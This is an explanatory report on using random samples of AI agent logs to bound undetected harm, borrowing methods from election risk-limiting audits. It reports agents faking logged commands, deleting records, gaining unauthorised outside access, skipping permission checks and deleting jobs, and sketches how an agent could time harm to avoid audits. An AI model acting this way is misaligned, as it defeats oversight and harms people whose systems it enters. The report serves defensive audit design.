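# How Much Sampled Review Bounds the Rate of Undetected Harmful Actions by AI Agents

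## What sampled review of agent logs can measure

Sampled review means checking AI agents by reading a small, random sample of their logs. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Companies now run so many agents that people can read almost none of what the agents do, and some harmful actions go unnoticed. If certain conditions hold, a random sample can put an upper limit on how common these actions are, even though it will miss most of them.

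### Agents, runs and logs

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that plans and acts in complex environments with limited human input. A language model picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the model uses the result to pick the next action. This loop repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a limit on time or cost. A run is one complete attempt at a task, and may take a handful of steps or several thousand. Its log records the agent's initial instructions, tools and constraints, each step of the loop, and the final output.

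The final output alone is a poor guide to harm. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent can bypass a security policy or skip a required confirmation and still give a correct answer. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely looked at action logs or reasoning traces while their agents worked, and some checked only the finished product.

AI companies' agents produce far more logs than people can read. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has monitors (automated systems, usually AI models, that read logs and flag suspicious ones) on its most-used internal platform. These flag about 100,000 logs a week, or one to two in every thousand. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) estimates from those figures that the platform produces 50 to 100 million logs a week, of which people read about 50. The paper puts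 the share of OpenAI's internal coding runs that monitors escalate for review at 0.001% to 0.01%. Hiring more reviewers would not make up the difference. When OpenAI set around 10,000 coordinated agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, the agents produced 130 billion tokens (word fragments) in 88 hours, which one person would need roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read.

AI models can read far more than people can, but *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) says that having a language model audit every recorded event is impractical in real deployments because of the cost and delay.

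Suppose a company's agents have completed 1,000,000 runs. The company has a log of each run, and it fixes a complete list of the logs, called the log inventory, before anyone draws a sample. Its review team can read a few thousand logs, which makes the team large by current standards. At the ratio Pistillo and colleagues infer for Anthropic, people would read at most one of the million logs.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

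Suppose 200 of the million runs contain a harmful action, and monitoring and review have so far identified 150 of them. Someone who asks how much harm goes undetected could mean any of four numbers.

| Quantity | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate | Share of all runs that contain a harmful action | 200 in 1,000,000, or 0.02% |
| Undetected rate | Share of all runs that contain harm nobody has identified | 50 in 1,000,000, or 0.005% |
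| Undetected count | Number of runs that contain harm nobody has identified | 50 |
| Chance of at least one | Probability that a batch of runs contains any undetected harm | Practically 100% for another million runs like these |

A safer agent lowers the harm rate and usually the undetected rate too, while a better monitor lowers only the undetected rate. So a company that catches fewer harmful runs this month than last cannot tell from that alone whether its agents have improved or its monitor has got worse. The miss rate differs from the undetected rate because it is the share of *harmful* runs that get past review, here 50 out of 200, or 25%. How serious a 25% miss rate is depends on how many runs were harmful.

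At a fixed undetected rate, the number of undetected cases grows with the number of runs. A rate of 0.005% amounts to 50 runs in this inventory and would amount to 5,000 in an inventory of 100 million. The chance of at least one undetected case also grows with the number of runs, though not in proportion. If each run independently had a one-in-a-million chance of containing undetected harm, a batch of a million runs would have about a 63% chance of containing at least one such case. For wrongly issued refunds, a company can reasonably focus on the rate. For an action that could do grave damage even once, it needs to know the chance of at least one case, which can be high even when the rate is very low.

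Rates also depend on which runs are included in the denominator. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. One incident consisted of four separate runs against the same target, so the four incidents comprised seven runs. The first scan covered roughly 141,000 logs from tests in which the company thought the model could have reached the internet. It found three of the incidents, comprising six runs, which is a rate of about one run in 23,500. A later search covered about 481 million logs, and dividing by that total puts the rate for all seven runs at about one in 69 million. The second rate would badly mislead anyone about to run another such test, because many of the logs in its denominator came from work unrelated to cybersecurity.

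### Random samples and upper bounds

In a simple random sample, every run in the inventory has the same chance of selection, whether or not it is harmful. A reviewer can therefore use the sample to draw conclusions about the runs outside it.

Suppose the team draws 300 runs this way, reads them and finds no harm. If 1% of all runs were harmful, each draw would have a 99% chance of being harmless, and the chance that all 300 were harmless would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Higher harm rates would make such a sample even less likely. But if the rate were 0.1%, the chance would be 74%, so finding no harm in 300 runs is little evidence against a rate that low.

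When a sample contains no harmful runs, the 95% upper bound is the rate of harmful runs at which such a sample would have a 5% chance of occurring. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the rule for early medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. The bound is the rate *p* that solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, where *n* is the number of patients. With 300 runs in place of patients, *p* is 0.99%, so the team can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of runs are harmful.

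A sample of 300 clean runs bounds the rate of harmful runs at 0.99%, which in an inventory of a million allows for about 9,900 harmful runs. Medicine has long had the same problem of finding no harm without being able to rule it out. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking two questions about any report of zero events: how thorough was the search, and how many patients did the researchers study, and for how long? Both questions also apply to reviews of agent logs. The size of the inventory hardly affects the bound on the rate. The same 300 clean runs drawn from 100 million would also give 0.99%, or 990,000 possible harmful runs.

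*Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) explains that 95% confidence describes how often a method gives correct results over a long series of valid uses. A company that ran this audit properly every month would, in the long run, report a bound below the true rate in no more than one month in twenty, but it would not know which months those were. People often misread 95% confidence as a 95% probability that the harm rate in this particular inventory is under 0.99%. To calculate that probability, the company would have to state before the audit how likely the various harm rates were.

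A random sample can bound the rate of harmful runs, but it is much weaker evidence about whether any harmful run exists. If one run in the million is harmful, a team that reads 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of drawing it. Sample-size formulas give how fast the bound on the rate tightens as the team reads more, but a team of this size cannot read enough to establish that none of the runs is harmful.

### Logs chosen because they look suspicious

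Most human review at AI companies does not start from a random sample. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which a monitor reads coding agents' logs, a further stage filters and summarises what the monitor flags, and a small team reads tens of the remaining cases each week.

A targeted search is much better than random sampling at finding harm. In its search of 481 million logs, Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude read the 9.2 million logs that the scan flagged. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. A random sample of 3,000 of the same logs would have had about a 1 in 23,000 chance of including any of the seven runs.

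Suspicion-led review gives no upper bound on the number of harmful runs. Suppose the monitor in the running example flags 1,000 runs, and the team reads them all and finds 40 harmful. The team now knows that at least 40 runs were harmful, but it cannot estimate from this review how many of the other 999,000 were. There might be none, or there might be 10,000 of a kind the monitor does not detect, and the team would have found the same 40 either way. It also cannot apply the 4% rate from the flagged runs to the rest, because the monitor selected those runs for looking suspicious.

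The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of listed companies in the United States. Its *AS 1105* allows auditors to select items that are "suspicious, unusual, or particularly risk-prone", but says that this is not audit sampling and that the results "cannot be projected to the entire population". Drug regulators treat voluntary reports of side effects from doctors and patients similarly. These reports are useful for spotting new dangers, but according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises against using them to calculate how often a side effect occurs.

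The two kinds of review combine easily. Under PCAOB's *AS 2315*, an auditor who examines some items in full leaves them out of the sampling, projects the sample's errors onto the rest, and adds the errors found in the full examination. The review team can likewise read all 1,000 flagged runs, then read 300 drawn at random from the 999,000 that the monitor did not flag. If those 300 are clean, the team knows of 40 harmful runs and can say with 95% confidence that there are no more than about 9,900 others. The bound now applies to harm that the monitor missed, which is much closer to what the company wanted to know.

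Having an AI model scan every log would remove sampling error, but the result would depend entirely on the scanner's ability to recognise harm. Anthropic tested a set of new monitors on its past incidents, and they missed the one that worried Anthropic most, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The model had written repeatedly in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. Having people carefully read a random sample of logs is one way to find out whether such a scanner misses some kinds of harm, if those kinds are not too rare.

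### Review after the fact

Reviewing a log after the fact limits harm only if someone can still undo the damage or stop the agent before it does more. In the PyPI incident, 15 systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Even if a company withdraws a package and changes its passwords, it cannot take back data that someone else has already copied.

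Delay makes this worse. In a letter to Anthropic, US Rep. Casar's office complained that the earliest incident known at the time, from April 2026, had gone undetected for roughly three months. The search in August then found another from January. Even when detection is quick, a long time may pass before anyone stops the run. Pistillo and colleagues describe a case at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged a run within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours before staff killed it.

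A bound on past harm is mainly useful for decisions about the agent's future, such as whether to let it keep working, what permissions to give it, and how closely to supervise it.

### What the bound takes for granted

The 0.99% figure is valid only if the sample meets the assumptions used to calculate it. Greenland and colleagues note that assumptions about random sampling look simple on paper but are hard to satisfy and verify in practice. Three assumptions matter most for agent logs.

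Sampled review assumes, among other things, that the inventory is complete. As PCAOB notes, an auditor who samples recorded items cannot discover items that nobody recorded. If 10,000 runs never reached the company's list, all of them could be harmful, and the clean sample of 300 would look the same. Techniques that protect logs from tampering do not help, because they can show that nobody altered a line after it was written but cannot reveal a line that was never written (Theodoro, 2026, *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*). Agents have deleted records of their own actions, and ordinary logging software loses records even when nobody interferes. Records can also be false. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites an investigation of an incident at OpenAI in which agents learned to fake the commands and outputs in their logs. Such techniques affected roughly 7% of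 the logs that the investigators reviewed.

The bound also assumes that reviewers recognise harm when they read it. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) analyses 104 audits of research transcripts, some of which contained deliberate sabotage. The human auditors reached an AUROC of 0.588, which is the probability that an auditor rates a randomly chosen sabotaged transcript as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would score 0.5. Sabotage in research is probably harder to spot than most harms, and a deleted database should be easier. Still, if reviewers are this inaccurate, finding no harm in a sample is very weak evidence that harm is rare, and having the same reviewers read more logs does not fix this.

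Finally, the agent must not be able to predict which actions will be reviewed. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) shows that a sampled bound can fail if the agent can tell before it acts whether that action will be audited. Drawing the sample after the run avoids this problem, but the review then comes too late to prevent the action. Even with sampling after the run, an agent that knows which groups of runs get the lightest review could choose to do harm in those groups.

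## How election audits limit risk, and what carries over to agent logs

Election officials also have to judge a huge number of records from a small sample. In a risk-limiting audit, they check randomly chosen paper ballots against the result the voting software reported, and continue until the evidence for that result is strong or they have counted every ballot by hand. The statistician Philip Stark introduced the method in 2008, and Colorado first ran these audits statewide in November 2017. The audit procedure addresses two of the conditions that a review of agent logs must also meet: a complete inventory and a draw that nobody can predict.

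### The steps of a risk-limiting audit

Suppose voters cast 1,000,000 paper ballots in a contest between two candidates. Scanners report 515,000 votes for one candidate and 485,000 for the other, a margin of 30,000 votes, or 3%. They also store a cast vote record for each ballot, showing how the software read it.

A risk-limiting audit assumes a paper trail so complete and accurate that a full hand count would show the true outcome (Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues, 2018, *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program*). Officials first need to establish this with a separate check, called a compliance audit. They also need a ballot manifest, which lists how many ballots each box or batch contains. Best practice is to count the ballots in each batch by hand, because a manifest copied from the scanners would make the audit depend on the software it is supposed to check.

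Officials then set the risk limit, say 5%, and generate a random seed in public, often by rolling dice. A published algorithm turns the seed into a list of ballots to fetch. Anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that officials fetched the right ones.

People read each selected ballot and compare it with its cast vote record. If a wrong outcome would have had at most a 5% chance of producing evidence this favourable to the reported result, officials stop and the result stands. Otherwise they draw more ballots and test again. The test is sequential, so it stays valid however often they check. If the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand, and that count becomes the official result.

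This version is a ballot comparison audit. Where scanners keep no record of individual ballots, officials can run a ballot-polling audit, which tests whether the reported winner is ahead in the sample. Polling needs many more ballots in close contests, because halving the margin roughly doubles the sample for a comparison audit and quadruples it for a polling audit (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026, *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*).

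### What the risk limit guarantees

If the reported outcome is wrong, the chance that the audit stops without correcting it is at most the risk limit. This guarantee holds whether the error came from a software bug, a careless operator or a deliberate attack on the scanners. It rests on a physical record outside the voting software, a property Fuller and colleagues call software independence.

A 5% risk limit means that if a reported outcome is wrong, the audit has at most a 5% chance of confirming it. The chance that a confirmed outcome is wrong also depends on how many reported outcomes were wrong before the audits. Suppose a state audits 1,000 contests at this limit, and 10 of the reported outcomes are wrong. The audits will confirm at most 0.5 wrong outcomes on average, so nearly all the confirmed outcomes will be right. If all 1,000 reported outcomes were wrong, the audits would confirm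 up to 50 on average, and every confirmed outcome would be wrong.

The risk limit also does not limit how often officials will have to hand-count a contest whose reported outcome was right. In an election, an unnecessary hand count wastes only time and money, since it confirms the right winner.

### Reducing the claim to an average

Each vote for the reported winner can count as 1, each vote for the loser as 0, and each blank or invalid ballot as ½. The reported winner really won exactly when the average over all ballots is above ½, and a polling audit tests whether it is.

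A comparison audit uses a different number, the overstatement. This is how many votes an error on one ballot added to the winner's reported margin. If the software recorded a vote for the winner and the paper shows a vote for the loser, the overstatement is 2. If the paper is blank, it is 1, and if record and paper agree, it is 0. Errors that hurt the winner count as negative, so every ballot's overstatement lies between −2 and 2. As Lindeman and colleagues set out, the reported winner really won if and only if the total overstatement is smaller than the reported margin. Dividing both by the number of ballots turns this into a claim about an average:

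average overstatement per ballot < reported margin ÷ number of ballots

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.03, so the outcome can be wrong only if the errors across the million ballots add up to at least 30,000 votes. Each ballot can contribute at most 2, so at least 15,000 ballots, or 1.5%, would have to contain an error. The chance of drawing *n* ballots without finding an error is then at most 0.985ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 199. If 199 sampled ballots all match their records, that is enough to confirm the result.

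This works because one ballot can change the margin by only a limited amount. Without that limit, a single unseen ballot could reverse the outcome, and officials would have to count them all.

For agent logs the list is simpler. Each harmful run scores 1 and each harmless run scores 0, so the average is the harm rate. The company claims that this average is below some threshold. The audit assumes the claim is false, and approves it only if the sample would be very unlikely under that assumption. When the sample contains no harmful runs, this means checking that the 95% upper bound is below the threshold. A threshold of 0.1% requires about 3,000 clean runs. If severity has a maximum, a company can also score each harm between 0 and 1 by how serious it was, much as risk-limiting financial audits score misstated sums of money.

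### The same audit with agent logs

| Election audit | Audit of agent logs |
|---|---|
| Claim: the reported winner got more votes | Claim: the harm rate is below a set threshold |
| Ballot manifest | Log inventory |
| Public seed, drawn after officials have fixed the results and the manifest | Public seed, drawn after the company has sealed the logs |
| A person compares a paper ballot with its record | A reviewer reads a log and decides whether the run was harmful |
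| Weak evidence leads to more ballots | Weak evidence leads to more runs |
| Last resort: full hand count | Last resort: full review, or suspension of the agent |

In an election, the margin follows from the votes, but a company reviewing agent logs chooses its own threshold. It has to commit to that threshold before drawing the sample, because otherwise it could pick whatever figure the sample happens to support.

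The last resort changes the most when election audits are adapted to agent logs. An election audit can end in a full hand count, which establishes who won. A team that can read a few thousand logs cannot read a million, so its last resort is usually to suspend the agent, which leaves the harm rate as uncertain as before. The guarantee is then that if the harm rate is at or above the threshold, the chance that the audit approves the agent is at most 5%.

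An agent that meets the standard can also fail the audit. Suppose the threshold is 0.1%, and the team can read 3,000 runs and approves the agent only if all of them are clean. An agent with a harm rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, has a 78% chance of failing. Election officials can accept a cautious stopping rule because a full hand count settles the result if the audit doesn't stop early. A company that would lose a useful agent has a strong incentive to set a loose threshold or find reasons to ignore the result.

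### Where the analogy fails

Ballot polling is a poor model for log review because vote shares in a contested election are usually near one half, while harm rates should be close to zero. A comparison audit is a closer model because it looks for rare errors, but those errors are still much more common than the harms a company would worry about. According to Fuller and colleagues, officials typically have to plan for margins as small as about 0.5%. A wrong outcome at that margin requires errors on at least 0.25% of ballots, which can be ruled out with a sample of about 1,200 ballots that all match their recorded votes. To show that fewer than 10 runs in a million are harmful, a company would need about 300,000 clean runs. Small samples work well in elections because it takes thousands of errors to change the outcome of a large contest, whereas ten harmful runs may be too many if each can do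 serious damage.

Agent logs also lack an independent paper record. A voter marks or checks a paper ballot, and the scanner cannot alter it afterwards. Software run by the company writes the log, and the agent may have access to the machine that stores it. When agents faked commands and outputs in their logs in the OpenAI incident, a reviewer comparing one part of a log with another might have found no discrepancy. Records that the agent cannot alter would be stronger evidence, such as those kept by a network gateway or by an outside company whose service the agent used.

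Lindeman and colleagues define a wrong election outcome as one that differs from what a full manual count would find, so people's reading of the paper ballots determines the right answer. By contrast, an agent run that leaked a password is harmful whether or not the reviewer notices. Without a correction for reviewers' mistakes, the risk limit therefore covers only harm that reviewers would recognise.

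Outsiders can watch and check an election audit themselves, but they rarely have comparable access to an AI company's logs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that they worked solely from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions, and the reviewers expected different terms for future work. Reviewing a company's written argument is useful but cannot replace drawing logs at random and reading them. To verify a log audit the way observers verify an election audit, outsiders would need to see the sealed inventory, the seed and the sampled logs.

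Finally, an agent can react to being audited, unlike a ballot. This is only partly a problem, because risk-limiting audits already allow for an attacker who knows exactly how they work. If the company seals the logs and then samples every run with equal probability, an agent gains nothing by choosing a particular run for its harmful actions. But it could still keep a run out of the inventory or falsify the log. It could also behave well until the company approves it and badly afterwards, a risk that election audits avoid because they check a vote that has already taken place.

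*Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring misses some agent use in ways that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the most important weaknesses in the monitoring, they did not name these weaknesses. That is only mildly reassuring, since a model that planned to use a weakness would have reason not to mention it.

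### Sealing the logs before the draw

The company has to finalize the inventory of runs before anyone knows the random seed used to draw the sample. Otherwise, whoever controls the logs, including an agent with access to them, can work out which runs the reviewers will read and remove evidence of harm from only those. If the sample is 3,000 runs from a million, they can leave the other 997,000 unaltered because no reviewer will read them.

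A company can seal a log by computing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The company hashes every log, combines the hashes into one, and publishes the result or gives it to an outside party before anyone generates the seed. When reviewers open a sampled log, they compute its hash again and check that it matches. The company should ideally hash each log as soon as the run ends, because the hash can't reveal earlier changes.

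The company should not choose the seed. Suppose 1,000 of the million runs are harmful and the company knows which they are. A sample of 3,000 has about a 5% chance of missing them all, so the company would need to try about 20 seeds on average to find one that gives a clean sample. Generating the seed by rolling dice in front of outsiders prevents this, as does taking it from a public service that releases fresh random numbers at fixed times.

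A company could also discard a bad sample and start again with a new seed. If it makes up to ten attempts, each with a 5% risk limit, the chance of approving an agent that should fail can reach 40%. Announcing each audit before it begins makes repeated attempts hard to hide.

The inventory also needs a rule for unfinished runs. For example, the rule could be to include every run that started in October, seal the logs a week after the month ends, and count any run whose log is still incomplete as missing.

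### Runs that never reach the inventory

Sealing protects only the logs on the list, and the list may omit the runs that matter most. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes agents that ran without any monitoring. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, that agent started others with a setting that skips permission checks. One of these deleted many jobs, which is how staff discovered the agents. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this.

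A sample of the company's logs, however large, could not have included these agents. Staff noticed them because the damage was obvious. If an agent had quietly copied files instead, staff might have noticed nothing. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the permission bypass, but according to the report, monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use of such clusters.

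The same report describes a different kind of gap, involving human contractors. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the recording of flagged traffic.

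Here the alarms were missing, but Anthropic still had the transcripts and could search them later. A Claude model read every human message and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from tests of the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Like any review of flagged logs, this review put no upper bound on misuse that the model failed to flag.

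An inventory should therefore list runs whether or not a monitor looked at them. Anthropic does not monitor some of its non-coding traffic, but it logs most of that traffic and could include it in a random draw. An inventory of only flagged traffic would have contained nothing from the contractor platforms for eleven months.

Companies can also leave out a group of logs because they do not think of it. In its previous risk report, published in February 2026, Anthropic did not consider the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Its first scan of its cybersecurity tests missed one of the four incidents because it had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the agent missed a set in which the model also had internet access, and staff found that set only in August, while gathering transcripts to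 share with METR. Rep. Casar's office had asked which time period, models and types of test the original 141,006 runs covered. An auditor should ask the same about any log inventory before drawing a sample.

### Counting missing runs as harmful

Election auditors assume the worst about ballots they cannot check. Some Colorado counties had older equipment that kept no record of individual ballots, and Lindeman and colleagues describe two ways to include such counties in a statewide comparison audit. Officials can work out the largest error a county could contain and subtract it from the winner's margin. If a county reported 6,000 votes for the winner and 4,000 for the loser, every vote for the winner might belong to the loser, so officials would subtract 12,000 votes. Alternatively, officials can sample from all counties alike and treat every ballot drawn from an older county as a two-vote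 overstatement. Lindeman and colleagues list both under the heading "Crude (and unpleasant) approaches" because either can force a full hand count in a close contest.

Both methods carry over to agent logs. Suppose the company knows that its agents completed 1,000,000 runs but has logs for only 999,500, and it wants to claim that fewer than 0.1% of all runs, or 1,000, were harmful. If it counts the 500 missing runs as harmful, it must show that fewer than 500 of the logged runs were harmful, which takes a sample of about 6,000 clean runs instead of 3,000. If 1,000 runs are missing, no sample of the rest can support the claim.

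Alternatively, the company can leave the 500 runs with missing logs on the list and count as harmful any that are drawn. This is easier but less predictable. A draw of 3,000 has a 78% chance of including at least one of them, in which case the sample is no longer clean.

The rule is harsh, since most missing logs probably result from ordinary faults. But it removes any advantage an agent might gain from deleting a log, and it gives the company a reason to fix its logging. If the company instead excluded runs with missing logs, each harmful run whose log disappeared would make the agent look safer.

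### When nobody knows how many runs are missing

Assuming the worst about missing logs requires knowing how many runs took place, and in the case of the unlogged agents, counting the logs would not have shown that any were missing. Election audits have a similar problem. Fuller and colleagues note that errors in the ballot manifest can invalidate an audit if they are about as large as the margin. But in their model, counting every batch by hand takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time in large states at moderate margins.

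One proposed method lets officials audit an election without a full hand-counted manifest. Officials weigh or measure the stacks of ballots, which might give each batch's size to within 10%, and compare these trusted estimates with the scanners' exact but untrusted figures. They then pick batches at random, giving larger batches a proportionally higher chance, and count those by hand. If every selected batch matches, then, except with a small probability fixed in advance, only a small share of the ballots is in batches with substantially wrong counts. The audit includes that probability and the remaining error in its overall risk limit. For a comparison audit in California with a 3% margin, the method would cut the total time by an estimated factor of about 438.

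The rough count is essential because officials draw batches based on their reported sizes. If the scanners reported that a full box was empty, the draw would never select it, but weighing the box would reveal the error. Unlogged agents are like that box, and a company would need a similar independent check to find them. Cloud bills and the model host's usage records might work, because an agent consumes computing power whether or not anyone logs it. If a cluster used a month's worth of model output and the inventory shows no runs there, the inventory is wrong.

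However, bills would not reveal small gaps, which matter more for logs than for ballots. With a threshold of 0.1%, a company might want to show that no more than 0.05% of its runs belong to groups with wrong counts. By the same arithmetic as before, it would have to recount about 6,000 randomly chosen groups and find no errors. That is practical only if software can recount them from records that the agents cannot change. If such records cover every run, the company may as well compare the two lists in full.

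Auditors normally pick an electronic record and look for the matching ballot. Fuller and colleagues also propose direct ballot selection, in which auditors pick a paper ballot, read the identifier printed on it, and look up the matching record. A company could likewise randomly pick traces that its agents left outside the logs, such as connections through a network gateway or changes to a code repository, and look for the logged run that produced each one. A trace with no matching log would reveal a run missing from the inventory, which auditors could not find by sampling from the inventory itself.

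The paper also identifies a weakness in this approach. If several ballots carry the same identifier, they all lead to a single record, and false records that match no ballot can go unnoticed. The paper's method therefore tests for duplicates. Traces from several agents could likewise lead to a single log, for example if the agents shared one account, so the company would have to check that the log accounts for every trace that points to it.

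## How many logs must be reviewed for a given bound

Once the company has sealed a complete inventory of runs, it can calculate how many its reviewers must read. The answer depends heavily on whether the company wants to bound the rate of harmful runs or their number, and on whether it expects the sample to contain any. The standard formulas assume that reviewers recognise every harmful run they read and draw runs one at a time. If either assumption fails, the company usually needs a larger sample.

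### The clean-sample formula and the rule of three

In the earlier example, the team had 300 clean runs and solved (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the rate *p*. To plan a sample, it sets *p* to the rate it wants to rule out, keeps the 5% risk limit on the right-hand side, and solves for *n* instead. This gives

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

rounded up. For a rate of 1%, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.01005, or 298.1, so the team must read 299 runs and find no harm in any of them. For a different risk limit, the company puts that figure in place of 0.05.

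| Harm rate to rule out | Clean runs at 90% confidence | At 95% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising confidence from 95% to 99% requires reading about 50% more logs, while ruling out a rate ten times lower requires reading ten times as many. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the same 95% figures for 1% and 0.1%, with the warning that "a bound is not a measurement". A team that reads 2,995 clean runs can conclude with 95% confidence that the harm rate is below 0.1%, but the true rate could be a tenth of that, or zero.

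The formula has a well-known shortcut called the rule of three. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* that of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p*. So *n* is about 3/*p*, and the upper bound after *n* clean runs is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting no complications in series of more than 30 patients. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with stressing that zero observed events do not imply zero risk.

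*On Estimating the Size and Confidence of a Statistical Audit*, by Aslam, Popa and Rivest, gives an easily remembered version of the rule for elections. Auditors should check enough items that they would expect to find three bad ones at the rate they want to rule out. At that rate, they would find at least one about 95% of the time. The expected number needed is 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. Some software reports a two-sided 95% interval, which splits the 5% between the two ends, so its upper limit after a sample with no bad items is about 3.7/*n*.

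### Why the size of the log barely matters for a rate

The formula does not include the inventory's size, which surprises many people. Aslam and his co-authors compare the problem to finding a black grain in well-mixed sand where a small fraction of the grains are black. A handful is enough, whether it comes from a cup, a bucket or a beach.

The size of the log matters slightly because the team never reads the same run twice, so each clean run it reads leaves fewer that could be harmful. To rule out a rate of 0.1%, the team needs about 2,590 clean runs from a log of 10,000 runs, 2,950 from 100,000, 2,990 from 1,000,000 and 2,995 from 100 million. A smaller log noticeably reduces the number needed only when the team reads a sizeable part of it.

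Rules that set a fixed percentage are therefore hard to justify. When Aslam and colleagues wrote, California required a 1% audit of its elections. They point out that a 1% sample is the right size only if the auditors want to detect about 300 bad items. If a company reviewed 1% of every log, it would read 100 runs from a log of 10,000 and could rule out a harm rate of about 3%. From a log of 1,000,000, it would read 10,000 runs and could rule out a rate of about 0.03%. In both cases, about 300 harmful runs could go undetected. A company that wants the same bound on the harm rate for every log should read the same number of runs from each, regardless of the log's size.

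### Bounding the number of harmful runs

For some harms, the company needs to limit the number of cases. Suppose the inventory contains *N* runs, of which *b* are harmful. The first run the team draws is harmless with probability (*N* − *b*)/*N*. If it is, the second is harmless with probability (*N* − *b* − 1)/(*N* − 1), because the team has already drawn one harmless run. The pattern continues through *n* draws, and the product of these fractions is the hypergeometric probability that the sample contains no harmful runs.

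With a large sample, multiplying thousands of fractions is awkward. Aslam and colleagues get the same probability by following the harmful runs instead of the draws. The chance that one particular harmful run is outside the sample is 1 − *n*/*N*. Given that it is, the next harmful run is slightly less likely to be outside as well, since one of the places there is taken. The chance that all *b* escape is therefore at most (1 − *n*/*N*)ᵇ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

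*n* = *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/*b*))

To rule out ten or more harmful runs in a million with 95% confidence, the team can leave at most 74.1% of the log unread, because the tenth root of 0.05 is 0.741. It has to read the other 25.9%, or about 259,000 runs.

Rivest's *On Estimating the Size of a Statistical Audit* (2006) had already proposed nearly the same formula, *N* × (1 − e^(−3/*b*)), as an estimate. The later paper proves that the version with the exact logarithm never gives too small a sample. It also tightens the formula by replacing *N* with *N* − (*b* − 1)/2. In the paper's tests on sets of up to 10,000 items, the tightened version was never more than one item too large.

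| Number of harmful runs to rule out | Clean runs needed from a log of 1,000,000 | Share of the log | Clean runs needed to rule out the same rate in an unlimited stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | about 2,990 | 0.3% | 2,995 |
| 100 or more | about 29,500 | 3% | 29,956 |
| 10 or more | about 259,000 | 26% | about 300,000 |
| 2 or more | about 776,000 | 78% | about 1.5 million |
| 1 or more | 950,000 | 95% | about 3 million |

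The two sample sizes agree when the sample is a small part of the log. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) shows why, starting from the same hypergeometric product. When the number of bad items *b* and the sample size *n* are both small compared with the total *N*, the logarithm of the product is close to −*nb*/*N*. Ruling out *b* bad items then requires *nb*/*N* to be about 3, which is the rule of three.

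Below about 100 harmful runs, the figures diverge because they concern different quantities. One is the number of harmful runs in this log, which the team could determine exactly by reading every run. The other is the rate in an unlimited stream, which reflects the agent's tendency to cause harm, including in runs that have not happened yet.

### When one harmful run is too many

For some harms, such as an agent copying its own model weights to an outside server, even a single case is unacceptable. To be 95% confident that no such run exists in the log, the team has to read 950,000 of the million runs. When every run is equally suspect, no other method of random sampling reduces that number, because a sample of *n* runs from a log of *N* contains a lone harmful run with probability *n*/*N*. A team that can read 3,000 runs would have to be more than 300 times larger to read that many.

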